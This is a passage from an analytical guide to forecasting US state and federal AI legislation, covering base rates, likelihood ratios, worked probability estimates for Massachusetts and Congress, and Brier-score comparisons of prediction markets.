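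A rule based on one fact about each bill therefore beat a language model given the text. That fits the earlier evidence that the legislature in which a member files a bill matters more than its wording. With earlier events added, the model beat the rule by only 0.03, equivalent to getting about two more adopted bills right, or about four more failed ones. All of the gain came from bills with recorded earlier events, and nearly two-thirds of the bills had none.

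The 0.96 result is unreliable because 64 percent of the bills predate the training of the models behind it. Their training data may have included news reports of the outcomes, and deleting "signed into law" from a summary doesn't remove what a model has already learned. When the researchers asked some of the models about recent events, the answers included facts from after the models' stated training cutoffs.

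Hindsight may also have affected the 0.89 result. In a check of 50 policies, the researchers kept 289 earlier events whose wording they could verify, but 229 of these came from analyses published after the date of the bill. An analyst who knows that a bill passed is likely to mention the events that led up to it. Recording forecasts for bills that are still pending and scoring them later would avoid this problem.

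The 38 percent adoption rate in this sample is not a base rate, because the researchers chose the 99 bills from 173 proposals, kept only those with a known outcome, and mixed federal bills with others from places where bills pass far more often. Among federal AI bills alone, the rate was 2.5 percent.

This difference also affects how often a prediction that a bill will pass is right. Suppose a model correctly classifies 89 percent of the bills that pass and 89 percent of those that fail. In a sample where 38 percent of bills pass, its predictions of passage are right 83 percent of the time. Among federal AI bills, where 2.5 percent pass, they are right only 17 percent of the time, because 97.5 percent of the bills fail and the model wrongly predicts that 11 percent of those will pass.

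### Republican and Democratic sponsors

Republicans sponsored a quarter of the state AI bills that Gluck and colleagues tracked in 2025, but two-fifths of those that passed.

| Sponsor's party | Share of bills introduced | Share of bills enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 75.2% | 59.5% |
| Republican | 24.8% | 40.5% |

The figures suggest that a Republican's bill was about twice as likely to pass as a Democrat's, but they are shaky. The enacted share includes bills on government use, and a share of exactly 40.5 percent requires at least 37 enacted bills, while the report's headline rate of 9 percent implies about 20. The partisan split also depends on the date. Gluck and colleagues note that Republicans had sponsored closer to three-quarters of the enacted measures before California's legislature passed its bills in September.

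Republicans also proposed more bills on government oversight and strategy, which pass more easily. These made up 43 percent of Republican bills and 27 percent of Democratic ones, but this explains little of the gap. Excluding them, Republicans introduced about 30 bills and sponsored six of the 20 that the report lists as enacted, a success rate of 20 percent. Democrats introduced about 115 and sponsored 13, a rate of 11 percent. (The remaining enacted bill, New York's budget, has no named sponsor.) With only six Republican successes, the difference could easily be due to chance.

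The state is a more likely explanation for the gap between the parties' rates. The six Republican bills came from Arkansas, Montana, Texas and Utah, and the 13 Democratic ones from California, Connecticut, Illinois, Maine, Nevada and New York. All 19 sponsors belonged to the party that controlled their legislature. New York's many failed bills also lower the Democratic rate. A forecaster who starts from the state's rate and checks that the sponsor is in the majority has no good reason to adjust again for which party that is.

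### Updating in odds form

Odds make it easy to combine a starting rate with new evidence. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 20 percent chance is odds of 0.25. To update, multiply the odds by a likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | bill becomes law) / P(evidence | bill does not)

For example, passing its first chamber raises the odds that a state AI bill putting duties on companies will become law. In the 2025 data, 17 of 160 such bills became law, so the starting odds are 17/143, or 0.119. All 17 had passed a chamber, as had at least 16 of the 143 that did not become law. Using 16 gives a likelihood ratio of 1 divided by 16/143, or 8.9. The new odds are 0.119 × 8.9 = 1.06, which is a probability of 52 percent.

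This reproduces the count of 17 laws from 33 bills that passed a chamber. The odds form is useful because the same ratio can be applied to a bill with a different starting rate. Frontier safety bills start at 25 percent, and the ratio raises that to 75 percent once a bill passes a chamber. Three of the four full frontier bills that passed a chamber became law, which matches, although four cases are too few to confirm the estimate.

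The ratio of 8.9 is probably somewhat too high, because the list of failed bills that passed a chamber may be incomplete. If there were actually 26 such bills instead of 16, the ratio would fall to 5.5 and the new probability to 40 percent.

The federal studies can supply similar ratios. Committees reported 13.2 percent of House bills in Yano and her co-authors' data, and 4.3 percent of House bills became law in Nay's data. If committees had reported nearly every bill that became law, being reported multiplies a bill's odds of becoming law by about 11. This is approximate because the two studies cover different but overlapping years.

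| New information | Starting chance | Multiply odds by | New chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| State company-facing AI bill passes one chamber | 11% | 8.9 | 52% |
| State frontier safety bill passes one chamber | 25% | 8.9 | 75% |
| House AI bill leaves committee | 2.5% | 11 | 22% |
| House AI bill has a majority-party sponsor | 2.5% | 1.5 | 4% |
| House AI bill has a minority-party sponsor | 2.5% | 0.4 | 1% |

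The last two ratios compare each party's record in committee with the average for all House bills. Using them here assumes that the advantage in committee carries through to enactment. Because most bills have a majority-party sponsor, having one raises the odds by only half, and a minority-party sponsor changes them more.

Multiplying several ratios can easily count the same evidence twice. Bills from the majority party are more likely to pass a chamber, so once a bill has passed one, the ratio for that stage already includes most of the advantage of having a majority-party sponsor. After that, the most useful new information is about the people who can still stop the bill. Virginia's HB 2094, for example, had passed both chambers but still faced a hostile governor.

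### When a whole year departs from the record

Applying a base rate means assuming that the coming year will resemble past years. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones gave the best-known reason to doubt this in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They argued that policy on most subjects barely changes for long periods and then changes greatly in a short time, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium.

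Their explanation starts from the fact that legislators can attend to only a few subjects at once. They leave the rest to small groups of specialists in committees, agencies and the affected industry, who mostly agree with one another and keep rivals out. This arrangement depends on the subject having a favourable public image. If the image turns bad, opponents can take their case to other committees, courts or levels of government, and each new dispute attracts more attention. One of their main examples was civilian nuclear power, which Americans associated with progress in the 1950s and with danger by the 1970s, and the industry lost its hold on policy.

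A focusing event, such as a disaster or a scandal, can start this process by making a harm suddenly visible. If the theory is right, an average over quiet years underestimates the chance of a large change, especially just after such an event.

**Gun laws after mass shootings.** In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) tested how focusing events affect legislation by comparing gun bills before and after mass shootings in the states where the shootings happened with those in all other states. Their data covered more than 20,000 bills in the 50 states from 1990 to 2014, of which nearly 3,200, or about 16 percent, became law. Poliquin reports that legislatures considered 15 percent more gun bills in the year after a shooting.

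In states where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws loosening gun restrictions doubled in the following year. Luca and colleagues found no significant effect on the number of laws where Democrats were in control, or on the number that tightened restrictions. Attention therefore gave the party in power an opportunity to pass what it already wanted, often the opposite of what many people outside the legislature were demanding.

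The study may understate the effect of the worst shootings. The 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting, for example, received national attention, so states without a shooting may also have responded, which would shrink the measured difference. The study also covers only the year after a shooting. Even so, it is good evidence against assuming that an alarming event will lead to stricter laws.

The history of data privacy laws supports the theory better. In March 2018, reporters revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. California passed a broad consumer privacy law three months later, partly to persuade a campaigner to withdraw a stricter ballot measure. No other state passed a comparable law in the next two years, but more states began passing them after that.

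| Year | States passing a broad consumer privacy law |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 |
| 2019–20 | 0 |
| 2021 | 2 |
| 2022 | 2 |
| 2023 | 7 |
| 2024 | 7 |

Congress passed no comparable law in that time. In July 2022 a House committee approved a federal privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it. A successor bill stalled in 2024. One of the main disputes was whether federal law should override state laws, and Congress is also divided on that question for AI.

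The burst of laws came in the states, five years after the scandal. By then, legislators had a tested text to copy, and most of them followed Virginia's law, which businesses found easier to accept than California's. A forecaster who expected the scandal to produce a federal law in 2018 or 2019 would have been wrong about both the place and the date, but assuming that the slow pace of 2019 to 2022 would continue would also have missed most of the laws.

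### Autumn 2026

Public attention to AI risk surged in September 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. The incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face had already led to an investigation in California, and it led to a lawsuit in November. Democrats won control of the US House that month.

Several of these developments fit Baumgartner and Jones's account. More people now associate AI with danger, and the dispute has spread from technology committees to attorneys general, courts and election campaigns. Senate negotiators are discussing a duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models, which no state frontier law contains. AI is also less polarised than guns. The Illinois House passed the state's frontier law unanimously, and the FRONTIER Act has equal numbers of Republican and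 Democratic sponsors. A surge of concern is therefore more likely to produce stricter rules on AI than a mass shooting is to produce stricter gun laws.

But the gun study also suggests that party control will determine which laws follow. A Republican legislature that distrusts regulation could respond to the same events by limiting developers' liability, or by copying Montana's "right to compute" law, which restricts the state's power to regulate AI. The White House opposed Utah's frontier bill even though its sponsor was a Republican, and the election did not change who is president. No AI incident so far has had victims as visible as those of a mass shooting. Most state legislatures don't meet until January 2027, so attention could fade before they vote.

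**What the midterms change in Congress.** Party control of the House affects whose bills advance. The most recent comparable change whose result Yano's data can show came in 2007, when Democrats took the House from Republicans under a Republican president. The share of Democratic bills that left committee rose from 5 to 18 percent, and the Republican share fell from 17 to 8.5 percent. Representative Greg Casar's proposed ban on AI that builds better AI should benefit from a similar change, since Casar will be in the majority. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who leads the FRONTIER Act with Democrat Lori Trahan, will lose that advantage, so having Trahan as the lead sponsor of a reintroduced bill would now help it more.

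The effect on what becomes law is likely to be much smaller. A Democratic House can hold hearings and pass bills, but it can't override a veto without many Republican votes. Casar's ban could therefore be much more likely to leave committee and still have almost no chance of becoming law before 2029.

Democrats also won the House halfway through Trump's first term. The main AI laws that Congress enacted in the next two years gave tasks to federal agencies and put no safety duties on companies, which suggests what kind can pass. Because Democrats now decide what reaches the House floor, a negotiated, binding federal bill with sponsors in both parties is somewhat more likely to become law, and a broad federal ban on state AI laws is less likely.

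The privacy record suggests that the larger effect will be in the states. Legislators already have three frontier AI laws to copy, and the four state legislatures that hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years will meet again in 2027. California will also have a new governor in January, so Newsom's record of vetoes and signatures will be a weaker guide to what the state enacts.

As with chatbot bills in 2026, a surge in frontier bills should change the expected number of laws more than any one bill's chance of passing. If legislators file many more frontier bills in 2027, the typical bill could be less likely to pass even if a record number become law.

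One way to allow for an unusual year is to average over two possibilities. States enacted three full frontier laws in 2025 and 2026, or 1.5 a year. The pace of privacy laws jumped once in the six years after California's, from two a year to seven, which is 3.5 times as many. If 2027 has a one-in-six chance of bringing a similar jump, the expected number of new frontier laws is

1.5 × (5/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 3.5) = 2.1

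The possibility of a burst therefore raises the expected number by about 40 percent. A forecaster who thinks the surge makes a burst twice as likely, at one in three, would expect 2.75 new laws. The comparison with privacy favors a higher estimate, because state privacy laws did eventually spread, while the gun study found no increase in restrictive laws. Even a forecaster who takes the surge seriously should expect only two or three new frontier laws in 2027.

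## Worked forecasts, and how to score them

Massachusetts has about a 28 percent chance of enacting a frontier safety provision by the end of 2027. The chance that at least one state joins California, New York and Illinois by then is about two in three. Congress has roughly a 30 percent chance of putting binding safety duties on frontier developers before January 2029, but only about a 10 percent chance of having those duties enforceable by then. Several inputs are judgements, and changing them can easily double or halve a forecast. Prediction markets are little help in checking these forecasts, because too few AI laws have had markets with usable prices.

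### A named provision: Massachusetts

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate added rules for frontier developers to a $575.4 million economic development bill. The bill also contains a disputed change to a voter-approved tax rebate law (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill*, 2026). The rules would require leading developers to undergo an independent review of their models' catastrophic risks at least every 120 days (Ryan, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, 2026). The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to stop development.

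Anthropic supports the provision. OpenAI argues that the provision would slow the release of models that improve cybersecurity, and it wants states to copy Illinois instead. OpenAI's head of state policy compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it.

The House passed its version of the bill 148 to 2 on 8 July, about two weeks before the Senate added the AI rules, so the House didn't reject the rules by leaving them out. Six negotiators have been working on a compromise since 30 July, including Senator Finegold, who sponsored the AI rules. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) points out that the bill can't carry over when the legislative term ends on 5 January 2027. The bill was still stuck on 3 December, and one House negotiator said lawmakers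 might not finish all 12 bills then in conference.

The question is whether Massachusetts will enact the provision by 31 December 2027. Any version that keeps safety duties on frontier developers counts. The pending bill is the main route to enactment.

| Step | Estimate | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both chambers pass the economic development bill in time | 0.75 | 0.60–0.90 | Massachusetts enacted one in each of its last five terms, but this one is late |
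| The AI rules survive the negotiations | 0.35 | 0.15–0.50 | Judgement: the sponsor is at the table, but only one chamber has approved the rules |
| The governor accepts them | 0.81 | 0.70–0.95 | Share of company-facing AI bills that governors let become law in 2025 |
| Product | 0.213 | 0.06–0.43 | |

If the bill fails, supporters can reintroduce its rules in a new bill in January. Frontier bills have had a 25 percent chance of becoming law, and perhaps a third of that chance falls in the first year of a two-year term, so the new bill would have about an 8.3 percent chance in 2027. The chance that the rules become law through either bill is 0.213 + 0.787 × 0.083 = 0.28.

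The low inputs together, including 3 percent for a new bill, give a forecast of 9 percent, and the high inputs together, including 15 percent for a new bill, give 51 percent. The inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so 15 to 45 percent is a more reasonable range.

The forecast is very different if the reference class is frontier bills that have passed one chamber, as this provision has in the Massachusetts Senate. Those bills become law about 75 percent of the time. But that rate comes from standalone bills, most of which had months left to pass. Negotiators can drop the AI rules and still pass the rest of the Massachusetts bill, as congressional negotiators did when they left the GAIN AI Act and preemption out of the defense authorization.

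The wording matters too. The obvious compromise is to keep a yearly audit like the one in Illinois and drop the 120-day reviews. If half of the versions that could pass made that compromise, the chance of the reviews becoming law would be about 14 percent.

### At least one more state

A forecaster may care more about whether any new state will act than about Massachusetts. A state counts as acting if it enacts duties to plan for, report or independently test for severe risks. Whistleblower protection alone, as in Connecticut, doesn't count.

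When several bills could each produce the outcome, the easiest calculation starts from the chance that they all fail. If each of n bills passes with probability p, and they are independent,

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a forecaster knows only that 30 AI bills are pending somewhere and wants to predict whether any of them will put specific duties on private companies. In MultiState's 2025 count, 2.3 percent of AI bills did so. The chance that at least one of the 30 does is 1 − 0.977³⁰, or 50 percent.

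Bills are not independent, though, because many of them face the same lobbying and a federal law could block them all. Suppose that in three years out of four each bill has a 0.1 percent chance of becoming law, and in the fourth, a good year, each has an 8.9 percent chance. The average is still 2.3 percent. The chance of at least one law is 3 percent in a bad year and 94 percent in a good one, or 26 percent on average. The expected number of laws has not changed, but they are concentrated in the good years, so more years have none.

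Nobody knows how many frontier bills legislators will file in 2027, so a yearly rate is more practical here. If laws arrive at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of at least one in t years is

P(at least one) = 1 − e^(−λt)

where e is about 2.718. This formula, from the Poisson distribution, also assumes that one law doesn't make another more or less likely. The American Enterprise Institute counted three states with frontier laws in October 2026. Three states in the three years from 2024 to 2026 is a rate of one a year, which gives 63 percent for the next year.

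That figure depends on the window. Leaving out 2024, when the only serious attempt ended in a veto, raises the rate to 1.5 a year and the chance to 78 percent. Either way, three events are very little data. With 2024 included, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate is 0.2 to 2.9 a year, which corresponds to a chance of 19 to 95 percent.

A one-in-six chance of a burst like the one in state privacy laws also raises the answer. A burst would multiply the expected number of laws by 3.5, to 5.25, and make at least one almost certain. The combined chance is 5/6 × 0.78 + 1/6 × 0.99, or 81 percent. Putting the average of the two rates, 2.1 laws, into the formula would give 88 percent, which is too high because it ignores the bunching of laws.

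These figures all assume that the remaining 47 states are as likely to act as the three that already have, which is doubtful. Apart from Massachusetts, none of them has come close to a full frontier law. One convention is to count an event that has not yet happened as half an event, which here means half a law in two years, or 0.25 a year. Doubling that rate to account for the surge in public concern and the three statutes that legislators can now copy gives 0.5 a year, or a 39 percent chance of at least one law within a year. Including Massachusetts raises the chance to 1 − 0.72 × 0.61, or 56 percent.

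The three methods give 63, 81 and 56 percent, which average 67 percent. A range of 45 to 85 percent seems fair. News from Massachusetts would change this forecast more than almost anything else, because a signature there would settle the question.

### A federal law before January 2029

Congress has not yet put safety duties on frontier developers, so the half-event convention is useful here too. Congress began debating such duties in earnest in 2023, and half a law in four years is a rate of 0.125 a year. The chance of a law during the next two-year Congress is then 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22 percent. Counting from 2018, when Congress enacted the first of its main AI laws, lowers the chance to 11 percent. The shorter window is better because hardly anyone was asking Congress for frontier duties in 2018.

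Conditions in late 2026 are more favourable than that record suggests. The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties, and senators have been negotiating a text that, Stan reports, would go further. But bills that fail can look just as promising, as the federal privacy bill of 2022 did. If signs this good appear before nearly every success and before two-thirds of failures, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. That raises the odds from 0.28 to 0.43, a probability of 30 percent.

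The estimates range from 11 percent, with the longer window and no adjustment, to 46 percent, with the shorter window and a ratio of 3.

Estimating from individual bills is a less useful check. About 2.5 percent of federal AI bills over the past decade have become law, and doubling that to account for text that passes inside other bills gives 5 percent. At that rate, seven independent bills would have a 30 percent chance of producing at least one law. But the House and Senate proposals on frontier AI are closer to one negotiation than to seven independent ones, so the result depends more on the number of bills assumed than on how Congress behaves.

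An outside forecast is somewhat higher. Metaculus, a site that pools its users' probabilities, asked whether the United States would mandate safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029. The forecast was 35 percent when the site listed it beside another question, *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025). The safety-check question also counts regulations and executive orders, so the implied chance of a statute was lower. The forecast is more than a year old and doesn't reflect the events of autumn 2026.

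Little of the 30 percent comes from the current Congress. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in September that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the midterms, although a few senators were still trying. The only realistic route left before 3 January 2027 is a provision in the defense authorization bill.

### An enforceable federal law by the same date

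A law signed in December 2028 would count for the federal forecast but would almost certainly not be enforceable three weeks later. The chance of an enforceable law therefore depends on when Congress acts. The shares and chances in the table are estimates that allow for the many laws Congress tends to pass in its final weeks and for a gap of about a year before companies must comply, as with the Take It Down Act.

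| If the president signs | Share of cases | Chance the duties are enforceable by the end of 2028 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.245 |
| January to June 2028 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.070 |
| July to December 2028 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.023 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.34 |

Multiplying by the chance of a law gives 0.30 × 0.34, or about 10 percent. If the conditional chance is between 0.2 and 0.5, and the chance of passage is within the range already given, the answer could be anywhere from 2 to 23 percent.

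Congress can choose a shorter gap between signing and taking effect. California's SB 53 took effect three months after Newsom signed it, going by the date Williams and Tobin-Miyaji give. Assuming a similar gap for a federal law would raise the forecast to about 17 percent. Allowing a law signed by the end of 2028 one more year to take effect would raise the forecast to about 23 percent, even though Congress would be no more likely to pass a law.

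| Forecast | Estimate | Range | A different starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts enacts the provision by the end of 2027 | 28% | 15–45% | 75%, from frontier bills that passed one chamber |
| At least one new state enacts a frontier law by then | 67% | 45–85% | 22%, from the record of the other states alone |
| Congress enacts binding duties before January 2029 | 30% | 11–46% | 15%, counting from 2018 with the same adjustment |
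| Those duties are enforceable by then | 10% | 2–23% | 17%, with a three-month gap like California's |

### Common errors

The 12 percent rate for state AI bills in 2025 is too high to use for a bill that would bind companies. Such bills have passed at rates of 5 to 11 percent, depending on the tracker, so 12 percent can be more than twice the right figure. The 2.3 percent rate is too low for such a bill, because most of the bills in its denominator never proposed a mandate.

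Counting a bill as enforced once it is signed would triple the federal forecast, from 10 to 30 percent. This error is hard to notice because news outlets report a new law the day it is signed and may say little when a legislature postpones it.

A forecaster can also count the same favorable evidence more than once. A House AI bill that leaves committee goes from a 2.5 percent chance to about 22 percent. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 because the sponsor is in the majority gives 30 percent, and then doubling them for cosponsors from the other party gives 46 percent. But the 22 percent already includes most of the effect of both factors.

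Must-pass bills cause the opposite error. Someone following Massachusetts S 2630, the frontier AI bill that trackers list, would have seen no progress and lowered their forecast, even though the Senate was approving frontier AI rules in a separate economic development bill. Forecasters also have to search the budget, borrowing and defense bills that legislators are likely to pass.

A correct forecast can be scored as wrong if the question resolves on a bill's title. A forecaster who predicted that Texas would not put TRAIGA's original duties on companies was mostly right, but would have been scored as wrong if the question was only whether "TRAIGA" would pass.

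### A resolution criterion

A good criterion names the duty, the place, the date and the text that decides the matter. For the forecast about a new state it could read:

> This question resolves Yes if, from 6 December 2026 to 31 December 2027, a US state other than California, New York or Illinois enacts a statute that requires developers of the most capable general AI models to do at least one of the following: publish and follow a plan for severe risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, or undergo independent evaluation for severe risks. A state official must be able to seek a penalty for a breach. The bill's number, title and main subject don't matter. The duties need not have taken effect. If the governor signs on the condition that legislators amend the law, and they enact the amendment by 30 April 2028, the question resolves on the amended text. Otherwise, it resolves on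 the signed text. A later repeal, court order or federal law doesn't change the result.

The sentence about amendments comes from the history of the RAISE Act. Governor Hochul has agreed to such changes, called chapter amendments, for somewhere between one in seven and one in three bills, according to figures in *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*. The width of that range makes it harder to forecast what a New York law will contain.

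To fit a question about enforceable law, the criterion would have to require that the duties be in force on the closing date and that no court order or higher law be blocking them.

### How markets and platforms have done

Prediction markets let people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be read as the probability of that event. The best record of these prices for AI laws comes from Manifold, where traders use play money. Two frontier AI bills, SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, have usable prices from before each state's governor acted.

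Forecasters disagreed about how much weight to give Governor Newsom's overall veto rate when predicting whether he would veto SB 1047. In *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, a commenter asked why the market's estimate was so high when Newsom vetoed only about 15 percent of bills. Others replied that he was a prominent target who wanted to be president and would be blamed personally. At some point before Newsom vetoed the bill, traders on Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* put 77 percent on a veto, 17 percent on a signature and 6 percent on the bill becoming law without one.

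The RAISE Act was the opposite case. Two Manifold markets gave it an 80 percent chance on 8 December 2025, but they had fallen to 43 and 49 percent shortly before Hochul signed it on 19 December. On Good Judgment Open, a forecasting site without trading, the crowd's forecast rose from 31 to 59 percent in one day.

The table compares these forecasts with a simple baseline, an 81 percent chance for every company-facing AI bill that reaches a governor. Lower Brier scores are better. The 8 December price is the only one with an exact date.

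| Forecast that the bill becomes law | Probability | Outcome | Brier score | Score of the 81% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, Manifold, during the debate over the veto rate | about 50% | Vetoed | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| SB 1047, Manifold, three-way market before the veto | 23% | Vetoed | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| RAISE, Manifold's *Status of the RAISE Act in New York on January 1, 2026*, autumn 2025 | 62% | Signed | 0.14 | 0.04 |
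| RAISE, Manifold, 8 December 2025 | 80% | Signed | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| RAISE, Good Judgment Open's *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)* (2025) | 59% | Signed | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| RAISE, Manifold, shortly before signature | 43% | Signed | 0.32 | 0.04 |

With the 23 percent price for SB 1047 and the 80 percent price for RAISE, the markets' average Brier score is 0.05, compared with 0.35 for the base rate. With the 50 and 43 percent prices, the markets average 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50 percent. The markets score better than the base rate in both cases, but only because of SB 1047. On RAISE, the base rate did as well as the best market price and much better than the others.

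The 81 percent forecast also has an unfair advantage on RAISE because it comes from the 2025 bills, which include the RAISE Act itself. Nobody could have calculated it in early December 2025. Using Newsom's record instead would have given an 85 percent forecast for SB 1047 and a score of 0.72.

Two laws are far too few to judge whether markets beat the base rate. With an 81 percent forecast, a veto adds as much to the total score as 18 signatures, so the score for a sample with one of each depends mostly on its share of vetoes. If markets really beat the base rate by 0.05 a question, and the gap typically varied by 0.25 from one question to the next, it would take about 96 separate laws to show it, or (1.96 × 0.25 / 0.05)². Several prices for the same law don't help much, since they share one outcome.

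The other questions add little. Metaculus' *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* (2023) stood at 10 percent, and neither required licences by the end of 2025. That forecast scores 0.01, but almost any sensible forecast would have scored well. Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* stood at 52 percent before SB 53 passed, for a score of 0.23. Its base rate depends on which part of the wording a forecaster follows, because one sentence counted any law on "AI regulation", which California passes every year, and another required a focus on safety.

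Traders in several markets bet on whether Congress would impose a moratorium on state AI laws in the 2025 budget bill. The surviving prices, all 1 percent or less, seem to date from after the Senate had voted to remove the provision, so they can't show what traders expected before the vote. The real-money market *Will California pass SB 1047 AI safety bill* has the same problem. It attracted 519 traders and $554,000 in volume, but its recorded trades, at a tenth of a cent for Yes, were made when the result was no longer in doubt. No usable price seems to survive from any market on the EU's postponement of its high-risk rules.

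These markets do show how often people argue about what they have predicted. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, and the Senate then considered a five-year compromise, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2025). Another Senate version let states regulate but withheld federal broadband money from those that did. The creator of Manifold's *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill?* had to decide whether losing money counted as a ban. In late June, the creator ruled that a penalty of $500 million per state would not count and that $40 billion might.

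The main RAISE market had a similar problem. Under its rules, a weakened law would still count unless it had become a fundamentally different bill. On 11 December, its creator added that a near-copy of SB 53 would resolve as a failure. Some of the later fall in the price may reflect doubt about whether the final text would count, though the other market, which required only a signature, fell almost as far. After the signing, the creator sold his position and asked two AI models to compare the original and final texts. Both answered that the RAISE Act had become law, and he resolved the market as a yes in January.

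Manifold's open market *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* stood at 24 percent in spring 2026. A law counts even if it preempts only some state AI rules or penalises states for having them. Executive orders don't count, nor do federal laws that displace state rules only by conflicting with them. If Congress passes no qualifying law by the deadline, the spring forecast will have a Brier score of 0.06.

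The four forecasts here should also be compared with a baseline. Past rates, with no adjustment for current events, give 25 percent for a frontier bill like the one in Massachusetts, 63 percent for a new state, 22 percent for a federal law and 7 percent for an enforceable one. If the adjusted forecasts are well calibrated, each has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability, and the four average 0.18. A Massachusetts law would settle both state forecasts, and the two federal forecasts are also linked, so even a very good score would be weak evidence that the adjustments helped.
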